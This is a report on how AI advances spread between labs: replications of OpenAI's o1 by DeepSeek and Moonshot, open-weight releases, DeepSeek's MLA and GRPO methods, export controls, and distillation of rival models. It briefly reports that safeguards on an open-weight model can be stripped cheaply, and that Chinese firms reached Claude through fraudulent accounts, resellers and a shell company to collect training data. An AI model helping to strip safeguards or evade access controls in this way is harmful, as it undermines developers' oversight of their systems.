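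The team also learned that the method needs a strong starting model. Early trials on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning alone brought large gains only at 32 billion parameters and above. A rival that had tried only small models could reasonably have concluded that the idea did not work, unless it already knew that OpenAI had succeeded.

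David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, offered a different explanation of DeepSeek's speed. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Guo and colleagues reply that some web pages in their data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they added none on purpose. They also applied reinforcement learning to a mathematics model from Alibaba, which could not have learned from o1's reasoning because it was released a month before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, against 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Tunstall, an outside expert quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, said he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replications suggested that the recipe works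 without OpenAI's outputs. On this evidence, copying may have helped, but it probably wasn't what made R1 possible.

### Who else followed, and when

DeepSeek was one of several groups that followed o1:

| Date | Model | AIME 2024, one attempt per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% |
| November 2024 | Moonshot k0-math | no comparable figure |
| Late 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% |
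| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI o1, full version | 79.2% |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% |
| January 2025 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% |

Moonshot reacted first. While o1 was still new, Jiang's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot* reported that the company had updated its chatbot to "think and reflect" on users' questions. This product description is weak evidence that Moonshot had trained anything like o1, and the company's series of models trained by reinforcement learning is better evidence. LongPort, an investment platform, lists a mathematics model in November, a model in December that also reasons about images, and k1.5 in January. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) covered k1.5 on 21 January, a day after R1 came out.

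Alibaba's open-weight QwQ caught up with o1-preview in mathematics but not in science. It scored slightly higher than o1-preview on AIME, a mathematics competition, but lower than o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that scored 63.6 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, QwQ scored 54.5 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for o1-preview.

R1 came closer, but it did not match o1 on every test either. It equalled the December version of o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but scored lower on GPQA (71.5 percent against 75.7) and on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (30.1 percent against 47.0). On the 2025 AIME, which was new, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent. By the standard Cottier used for GPT-3, R1 would not count as a replication.

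American companies may have been faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour, which it considers plausible, that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the announcement. The same article notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek was probably longer than 130 days.

Groups that came after R1 had a much easier task because DeepSeek published R1's weights and training recipe. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* says that R1 also powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought, and that R1's success revived open-weight work among Chinese companies.

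### Knowing that something is possible

Epoch AI compares these episodes to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. Once a laboratory announces a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and direct their effort to it.

Such news helps a research manager mainly by removing the risk that an idea cannot work at all. Before o1, a company could spend months on reinforcement learning and get nothing, as DeepSeek did with its small models. A team that failed had no good way to tell whether the idea was wrong or they had chosen the wrong model, reward or settings. After o1, the team knew that some version of the idea worked, so it made sense to keep changing the details. The announcement also made it easier to ask for people and chips.

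An example from biology shows how far a rival can get on this kind of information. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, was far better than any other. Outsiders knew the broad design, in which a single network used attention to compare related protein sequences and produced a finished structure from them. They did not know the exact architecture, or the error measures and other techniques used in training. A small academic team used what was known to build its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method.

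In seven months, the team got most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Epoch AI, reading the scores off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold at 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 at 90.2 percent on a measure of how closely the predicted protein shapes match the real ones. The gap of about ten points roughly indicates how much the unpublished details improved accuracy, though the academics also used less computing, perhaps half as much.

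Knowing that something is possible helps only those with the resources to try it. University researchers could try to match AlphaFold 2 only because their model, RoseTTAFold, took so little computing to train. Epoch estimates that it used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half a percent of what GPT-3 took. The GPT-3 paper described its model in much more detail than DeepMind's early account of AlphaFold 2, yet no university matched GPT-3 on its own within two years.

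### Why reasoning models spread faster

Apart from Gopher, which DeepMind kept to itself, the earliest GPT-3-like models from other developers date from May 2021, according to Cottier, a year after the GPT-3 paper. R1 and Kimi k1.5 took a little over four months to match o1, so by the same measure rivals were about three times as fast with o1, rather than five. The gap is wider for weights that anybody can download. In November 2022, more than 29 months after the paper, Cottier was still 90 percent confident that no model with downloadable weights was clearly better than GPT-3, while R1's weights were available on the day of its release.

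One explanation is that more groups were able to try. Epoch's database lists 3 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of May 2020 and 329 by the end of 2024. Even if the typical team got no faster, the fastest of thirty teams will usually finish sooner than the fastest of three, and people remember the date when the fastest team finished. This probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because Google and DeepMind had all the resources they needed in 2020 and still took many months.

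The cost of the method also mattered. Guo and colleagues put R1's reasoning training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The two main training runs took about 12 days in total on 512 chips. OPT-175B's final run cost nearly six times as much and took 33 days. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out failed experiments and, more importantly, the training of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 started from. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula C = 6 × N × D its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. Building a reasoning model from scratch therefore took more compute than building GPT-3. Reasoning training was cheap only for groups that already had a strong base model, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all did by late 2024.

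Rivals matched o1 sooner than GPT-3, probably mainly because they could build on models they already owned. Matching GPT-3 in 2020 required a company to pay for a complete training run larger than any it had attempted. To match o1, a company could add a few weeks of training to an existing model, and try again the following week if that failed.

Several groups may also have been working on the problem before September 2024. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes the combination of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used for Go as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". Sequoia is an investment firm introducing an interview with o1's makers, so it is not a neutral source, but published research supports the claim. Other researchers had published work on rewarding correct reasoning before o1 came out, and members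 of DeepSeek's team had described GRPO, the method it used for R1, in an earlier paper.

The similarity between R1 and Kimi k1.5 is harder to interpret. Both teams dropped tree search and step-by-step rewards, and neither used a second network to predict results. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* reports that both also fine-tuned their models on long worked examples before the reinforcement learning. The two models came out within about a day of each other, so neither team can have copied the other's publication. But their work was not fully independent, because both teams had seen OpenAI's announcement and could read the same earlier research.

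The dates don't show how much work DeepSeek did before o1 was announced. Meta needed only 78 days for OPT-175B, so a good team that already had a base model could have started in September and finished by January. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions experiments on Alibaba's mathematics model "prior to the launch" of o1, but "prior" may refer to the release of Alibaba's model and not to the experiments.

Nobody seems to have made an estimate for o1 like Cottier's six months for GPT-3. The ingredients were more widely available in 2024 than in 2020, and each attempt cost an established developer much less. Rivals would therefore probably have found the method within months even if OpenAI had said nothing. But OpenAI could hardly have said nothing for long while selling the model, since any customer could see that it solved problems GPT-4o could not.

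## What others learn from published papers and downloadable weights

Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that a reasoning model was possible. When DeepSeek released R1, they got a working one and an account of how to train another. Most releases fall between these two. A developer can publish everything people need to use a model while holding back much of what a rival needs to build the next one.

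### What each kind of release gives away

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can do with it | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Try the method on a model of their own | Weights, code, data and most failed attempts |
| Weights | Run the model, modify it and inspect its architecture | How the developer trained it |
| Weights and a technical report | Run and modify the model, and copy the main training steps | The training data and the rules for selecting it |
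| Weights, data and code | Repeat the training, or change one ingredient and compare | Abandoned experiments and the team's practical skill |

A paper alone can teach a lot if it is specific. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how DeepSeek collected text for a small mathematics model from Common Crawl, the public archive that also supplied much of GPT-3's text. They trained a simple classifier on 500,000 mathematical web pages and 500,000 random ones, used it to rank 40 billion pages, and kept the highest-ranked. Then they looked for websites where they had kept more than a tenth of the pages, marked the mathematical parts of those sites by hand, and retrained the classifier on pages it had missed. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. They stopped because the third round had already found nearly 98 percent of that text.

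Any group with a few engineers could build a similar collection from this description. Few developers explain their data so fully, perhaps because better data gives them an advantage over competitors. In an experiment in the same paper, Shao and colleagues trained copies of one small model on different collections of mathematical text, using the same number of tokens each time. On a test of grade-school problems, the copy trained on DeepSeek's collection scored 23.8 percent, while the best copy trained on a public collection scored 14.3 percent. The paper also reports that training on scientific papers, a common practice, brought no notable improvement, so readers don't have to test this themselves.

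Anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip the most expensive step in building a model. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Recipients can also undo some of the developer's choices. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a leading open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu. But recipients get "parameters without the process", as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* puts it, so the weights alone don't show them how the model was made.

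A technical report describes the order of the training stages, the algorithms and many of the settings. It usually gives the amount of training data but not the data itself. DeepSeek disclosed that V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, but nobody can reconstruct the dataset from that number. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who works on Ai2's Olmo models, also sees a general lack of frontier-quality post-training recipes, especially for adapting a model to a specialised business task.

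Only a full release, such as Olmo or Apertus, lets outsiders test why a model turned out as it did. If they can pay for the computing, they can remove one source of text, train the model again and compare the results. A permissive licence lets a company build a product on the model but gives it no information about the training.

### How one method spread from DeepSeek to other groups

In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, or MLA, with its V2 model. MLA reduces the working memory a model needs while it generates text. For each new token, attention draws on information from all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the server stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which is used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Attention has many parallel "heads", and in the original design each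 has its own keys and values. With long texts, the stored keys and values can take up more memory than the chips have available.

The older remedy lets several heads share keys and values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, where 32 heads share 8 sets, which cuts the store to a quarter. DeepSeek went further and compressed everything attention needs to know about a token into one short list, c:

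c = A × h

k = B × c, and v = D × c

Here h is the network's internal description of the token, and A, B and D are tables of weights that the model learns in training. The server stores only c, from which it could rebuild the key k and the value v whenever it needed them. It can even skip the rebuilding. To judge relevance, it multiplies the new token's query, q, by each earlier key, and as *MLAfication* (2026) sets out, the order of the multiplications can change:

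q · (B × c) = (Bᵀ × q) · c

The server therefore transforms the query once, using Bᵀ (the table B with rows and columns swapped), and compares the result directly with every stored c. A similar rearrangement works for the values.

Models usually mark a token's position by rotating its key, which would spoil the shortcut, so DeepSeek put the position in a separate short key that all heads share. According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), each token then needs 512 numbers for c and 64 for the position, or 1,152 bytes per layer at two bytes each. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the total for DeepSeek-V3 at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 192 to 328 for models that use the older remedy. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 7 gigabytes instead of 19 to 33, so the same chips can serve more customers or handle longer texts.

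DeepSeek kept MLA for V3 and V4, and others began to work on it. *AMLA* (2025) describes software for running MLA on Huawei's Ascend chips, which suit it well because it needs less memory traffic and more arithmetic. Researchers also found ways to add MLA to existing models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, in which a developer rewrites the model's shared keys and values as if every head had its own, compresses them mathematically into a common list, then trains the model a little longer so that it adapts. A developer can therefore adopt MLA without paying for a new pre-training run.

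By July 2026 Moonshot, one of DeepSeek's strongest competitors, had adopted the method and built on it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the same two-part layout, but Moonshot removed the position information from both parts. In November *NVFP4-MLA* proposed storing the compressed lists in four-bit numbers, which would save still more memory.

The published equations were not enough for everyone to use MLA well. More than a year after DeepSeek published MLA, *Understanding Bottlenecks* reported problems with the available software and failed to demonstrate the method's benefits in its tests.

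Shao and colleagues published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind R1, in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Training with GRPO, using 64 answers per question, raised their small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows that DeepSeek later used GRPO in its general models too. Outsiders could have tried the method as soon as it was published, but a five-point gain on a small model gave them little reason to expect anything like R1.

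GRPO was published in 2024, but other groups did not know it was worth copying until R1 showed what it could do. They then took it up quickly. By May 2025 *DeepDiver* (2025) was using GRPO to train a model to search the web. Two months later *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) proposed a different way of averaging over the tokens in an answer and drew on Dr. GRPO, another group's published correction. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), already covered the method.

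### Who builds on whose models

The flow of weights between the United States and China has largely reversed. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, reports that many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's Llama after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Lambert says researchers in both countries used to experiment on Llama by default and now use Alibaba's Qwen. By September 2025, 63 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models. theCUBE Research, citing other reports, says developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

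Chinese companies also build on each other's models. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had adapted from Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Lambert thinks this open sharing gives Chinese laboratories an advantage, because good ideas can become common standards faster.

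American companies have become large users too. The House committees studied Anysphere, the delivery company DoorDash, and Airbnb, which uses Qwen in a customer service agent. When Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not at first say that the model was built on Kimi, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). Dependence on downloaded models is hard to measure because a company can rename one and release it inside another product.

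The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to whichever model they choose. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese, and that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay from the technology analyst firm RedMonk, cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5 percent of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63 percent in about August 2026. The two sources' figures don't quite agree and probably cover different customers, but the rise is far too large to be a measurement error.

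These shares don't apply to the whole American market. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models and prices, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which tends to overstate the use of open-weight models. The data also leave out everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, which has the opposite effect.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of use in research papers and patents. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for five families of open-weight models and found that Chinese and American researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Among company researchers, each country slightly preferred its own models. Researchers may mention a model for any reason from building on it to criticising it,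 so mentions are evidence of attention more than of dependence.

US patents, by contrast, often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments keep the names of Chinese models out, and that American companies use these models more than their patents show. This is plausible, and Anysphere's initial silence about Kimi is consistent with it. But some of the gap may be due to publication delay. US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so an application filed when R1 came out would have appeared only around July 2026.

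To gauge how much outsiders improve the weights they download, the same study compared 189 official Chinese and American releases with 1,792 models derived from them, using six benchmarks and data up to March 2025. In every size class, the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the official versions. Their advantage was largest below 10 billion parameters and shrank as models got bigger.

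This overstates what a typical outsider achieves. One official Qwen model had 207 descendants in the comparison, and the best of 207 attempts will look good partly by luck. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the tests, which were public. Still, many people without the original data or much computing power seem able to improve a small model for a chosen task. The results provide much less evidence about whether they could improve a leading model.

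### Did US export controls push China towards open models?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese developers released many more open-weight models over the same years. The two could well be connected, because a company short of chips cannot serve customers worldwide from its own data centres, but it can publish weights for them to run on their own computers. A developer who fears losing access to American services also has good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

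Jin and colleagues tested this with data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers who want to work on someone else's project usually make a personal copy, called a fork. The researchers counted weekly forks around the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared each week with the one just before the event, and compared projects related to language models with other projects.

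Weekly forks (copies) per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the group associated with China and by 0.012 in the American group, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects compared with one for every 83. The difference was clearest around the controls that directly limited access to chips.

The weakest part of the design is how it tells the two countries apart. Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were, so they assigned forks made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study did too, its "Chinese" period covers 18 hours, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York. A longer period will show a larger absolute increase even if forking grows by the same percentage everywhere. If activity were spread evenly over the day, this would account for a threefold difference.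 The study found a twelvefold difference, so the longer period probably isn't the whole explanation, but it makes the exact figures hard to trust.

Timing also complicates the results. The baseline week for the October 2022 controls fell in China's National Day holiday, when many programmers were away, so their return to work would have looked like a response to the controls. DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 controls, and excitement about the model could have raised the number of forks even without the controls. The comparison with other software projects should remove most of the holiday effect but not the effect of V3's release. The 0.143 and 0.012 figures do not include that correction.

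Even a perfect measurement would show only that Chinese programmers copied more code after these events. It could not establish that the controls caused the increase, let alone that they caused companies to release weights. Jin and colleagues are careful to describe their findings as an association.

Other evidence suggests that the controls were one of several causes. Luong traces official support for open-source AI to China's national AI plan of 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls. She also reports that the number of Chinese open models in Epoch's database grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, a much faster rate than the American growth from 213 to 622, although American developers added more models. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, worked under the same controls as its rivals but kept its best models closed until June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute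 the change to competition from companies that were giving good models away.

### Why developers release weights, and why some have stopped

Releasing weights makes the most commercial sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere. RedMonk's examples include Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models; IBM, which sells consulting; and Alibaba and Google, which sell cloud computing. Meta could pay for Llama out of its advertising profits.

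Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no older business to support them, gain attention from openness. Luong argues that a widely downloaded model helps a new company attract staff, investors and customers, and Meinhardt and colleagues say that researchers at these laboratories value the standing it gives them in the field. These start-ups may also give up less revenue than an American company would, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

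Beijing supports the developers of open models, with an investment fund of about $8 billion among other things, because these models spread quickly through the economy and reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. The House committees see a plan to make other countries dependent on China, and they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Beijing could have both motives, and a company that downloads Qwen because it is cheap contributes to either aim.

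American companies argued publicly for openness in July 2026, after the White House floated a ban on using Chinese models. In a letter that Microsoft (2026) posted, they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. RedMonk counted 235 signatories within about a week, including OpenAI and Google. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes Anthropic as the clearest public sceptic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open-weight models are harder to control because a developer cannot withdraw or update them after release. Both sides have a business interest in their positions, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia, on the other side, sells chips.

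Several developers have nonetheless become less open. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but never released the weights of Behemoth, a later and much larger model. In spring 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and called it unsuitable for open release. It then promised to release the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model it had trained on Spark's outputs, but had not done so by early September.

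Alibaba now also sets licence terms by model size. It opened Qwen 3.8-Max, which had been closed, in two versions. The 27-billion-parameter version has a standard open-source licence, so developers can build on it freely. The 2.4-trillion-parameter version has a licence that restricts commercial use, which gives Alibaba more control over who profits from it.

Meinhardt and colleagues found that Alibaba and DeepSeek dropped many of their licence restrictions between 2024 and 2025. But in 2026 Moonshot gave K3 a stricter licence than K2, and the House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

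Money is probably the main reason for the retreat. Each new model costs more to train, and a company that gives away its best one has to recover the cost some other way. According to RedMonk, American developers also hold back partly because they fear that rivals will train on their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that American open-weight models will start regaining users in early 2027.

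American policy could speed this up. Anysphere has told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. The committees want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to the country's closed frontier models for use in training.

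## Training on the outputs of a rival's model

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret still sells the model's answers, and a competitor who buys those answers can train its own model on them. This practice, called distillation, can pass some of a closed model's ability to a rival even if nobody publishes a paper or steals a file. In 2026 it became the most disputed way that Chinese companies learn from American ones.

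### Copying probabilities and copying text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original method of distillation in 2015. A "student" model learns to match the probabilities produced by a stronger "teacher" (Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). The method was meant for image and speech recognition, but it also works for language models (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

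The developer runs teacher and student on the same text and measures, at each point, how far apart their probabilities for the next token are, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's probability for the same token, and Σ means adding up over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the teacher gives "years" 80 percent, "months" 15 and "days" 5, while the student gives them 50, 30 and 20:

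0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.3) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.2) ≈ 0.20

The training software then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number. From a single position in the text, the student learns that "years" is the best choice and that "months" is three times as likely as "days".

A rival can rarely do this with a closed model, because a paid service normally returns text and not the full list of probabilities. The rival instead sends in prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model to predict them, just as if people had written them. The loss for each token is:

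loss = −ln q

This time q is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "years", the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the student learns nothing about how "months" compares with "days". To learn that, it would need many answers to the same prompt, including some that said "months". Averaged over the teacher's answers, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. With unlimited answers, both methods would therefore train the student toward the same result, but a rival with a limited number of answers gets a rougher copy.

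The student model picks up whatever is visible in its teacher's text, such as a way of working through problems, a tone or a preferred layout, and may even pick up the teacher's name. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand say this is why some models from other companies introduce themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

A model's answers don't show how its developer made it. A rival that trained on o1's answers in 2024 would have got worked solutions, but not the learning algorithm, the training problems or the reward. When OpenAI released a better model, that rival would have had to collect answers again. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned about this dependence in November 2024, in a paper on how they used about 5,000 answers from o1 to train a Qwen model. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times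 from November 2026, describes their project.

Competitors can also use a stronger model to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or to grade another model's attempts at them. People often call all of these uses distillation, although only some involve imitating the stronger model's answers.

### What smaller models learned from R1

DeepSeek ran one of the most informative public experiments on its own model. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares the results:

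| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a Qwen model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without R1's examples, reached only 47.0 percent. A model that learns by trial and error has to find a good solution before it can earn a reward, whereas a student trained on R1's answers is shown good solutions from the start. Small models gain the most from these examples, since DeepSeek's early attempts to train them by reinforcement learning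 alone had made no progress.

Smaller students lose more on some tests than on others. The 7-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME, 55.5 percent to 44.6, but did far worse on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, 49.1 percent to 73.3. The smallest student scored 33.8 percent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25. A small model can apparently learn a way of reasoning from examples, but it has less room for the facts that science questions require. Scores on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, would by themselves greatly overstate how much of R1's ability the students acquired.

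The extra training was very cheap. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. One pass through that much text with the 32-billion-parameter student takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about a quarter of a percent of what it took to train GPT-3, but it doesn't include Alibaba's pre-training of the student model or DeepSeek's training of the teacher.

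The largest student needs far less memory than R1 but almost as much arithmetic to run. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while the student uses all of its 32 billion.

### How much computing distillation saves

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to estimate from results like these how much compute distillation saves. The distilled Qwen models matched ordinary models' GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. Ho found such a large difference suspicious and looked for evidence that covered a wider range of abilities.

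One of Ho's examples is Ai2's Olmo 3, which he says outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, that takes a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of Ai2's recipe, and Stanford HAI credited Olmo's results to careful selection and cleaning of the data. Ho therefore treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

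His other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones. Judging by how fast they run, they may have several times fewer parameters. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do quite a bit worse on other tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge. This example also concerns the size of the finished model more than the cost of making it, since OpenAI had to train the large model first.

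From this, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can improve compute efficiency several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. He calls some of the evidence "shoddy" and notes that one example is measured in tokens and the other in parameters, so it isn't clear how either converts into compute.

He adds four caveats. The student can't be too small, and he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the teacher's full range of abilities. Distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere. The leading companies could keep their best models to themselves. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, including the software and practice problems for it.

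His estimate is also based on developers who distilled their own models or open ones. A company that collects answers from a competitor's model probably saves less, because it has to pay for access or get round a ban, and often sees only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### What Anthropic and US agencies allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale" distillation. It reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies went through resellers.

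Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted help with coding and with tasks in which the model uses software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade other answers, and to find acceptable replies to questions that are politically sensitive in China. Anthropic said it had identified the companies "with high confidence" from technical data about the requests, and had traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

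Ho thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total a little over a billion tokens, less than a third of the amount needed to distil R1. That could improve a chosen skill, but it's too little to explain a whole model.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

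The numbers grew a great deal by September, when Anthropic published a second account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
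| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals can't be compared directly. Per day, DeepSeek's traffic was about half of Alibaba's. The other two companies are MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company and that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

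Not all of this traffic would have become training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers believing they came from Kimi, and that Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It also says Alibaba used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its models. The counts are therefore better evidence of how much these companies used Claude than of how much their models learned from it.

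The same month, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that distillation forms "the core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This argument is weak, because the effort a company puts into collecting data is a poor measure of how much the data improves its model.

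Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original version. DeepSeek did update its models later, which may explain some of the entries.

### How China, Washington and the industry responded

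The Chinese companies have said little about the September accusations. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's account. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies in the agencies' advisory responded either. DeepSeek had earlier denied intentionally training R1 on OpenAI's outputs.

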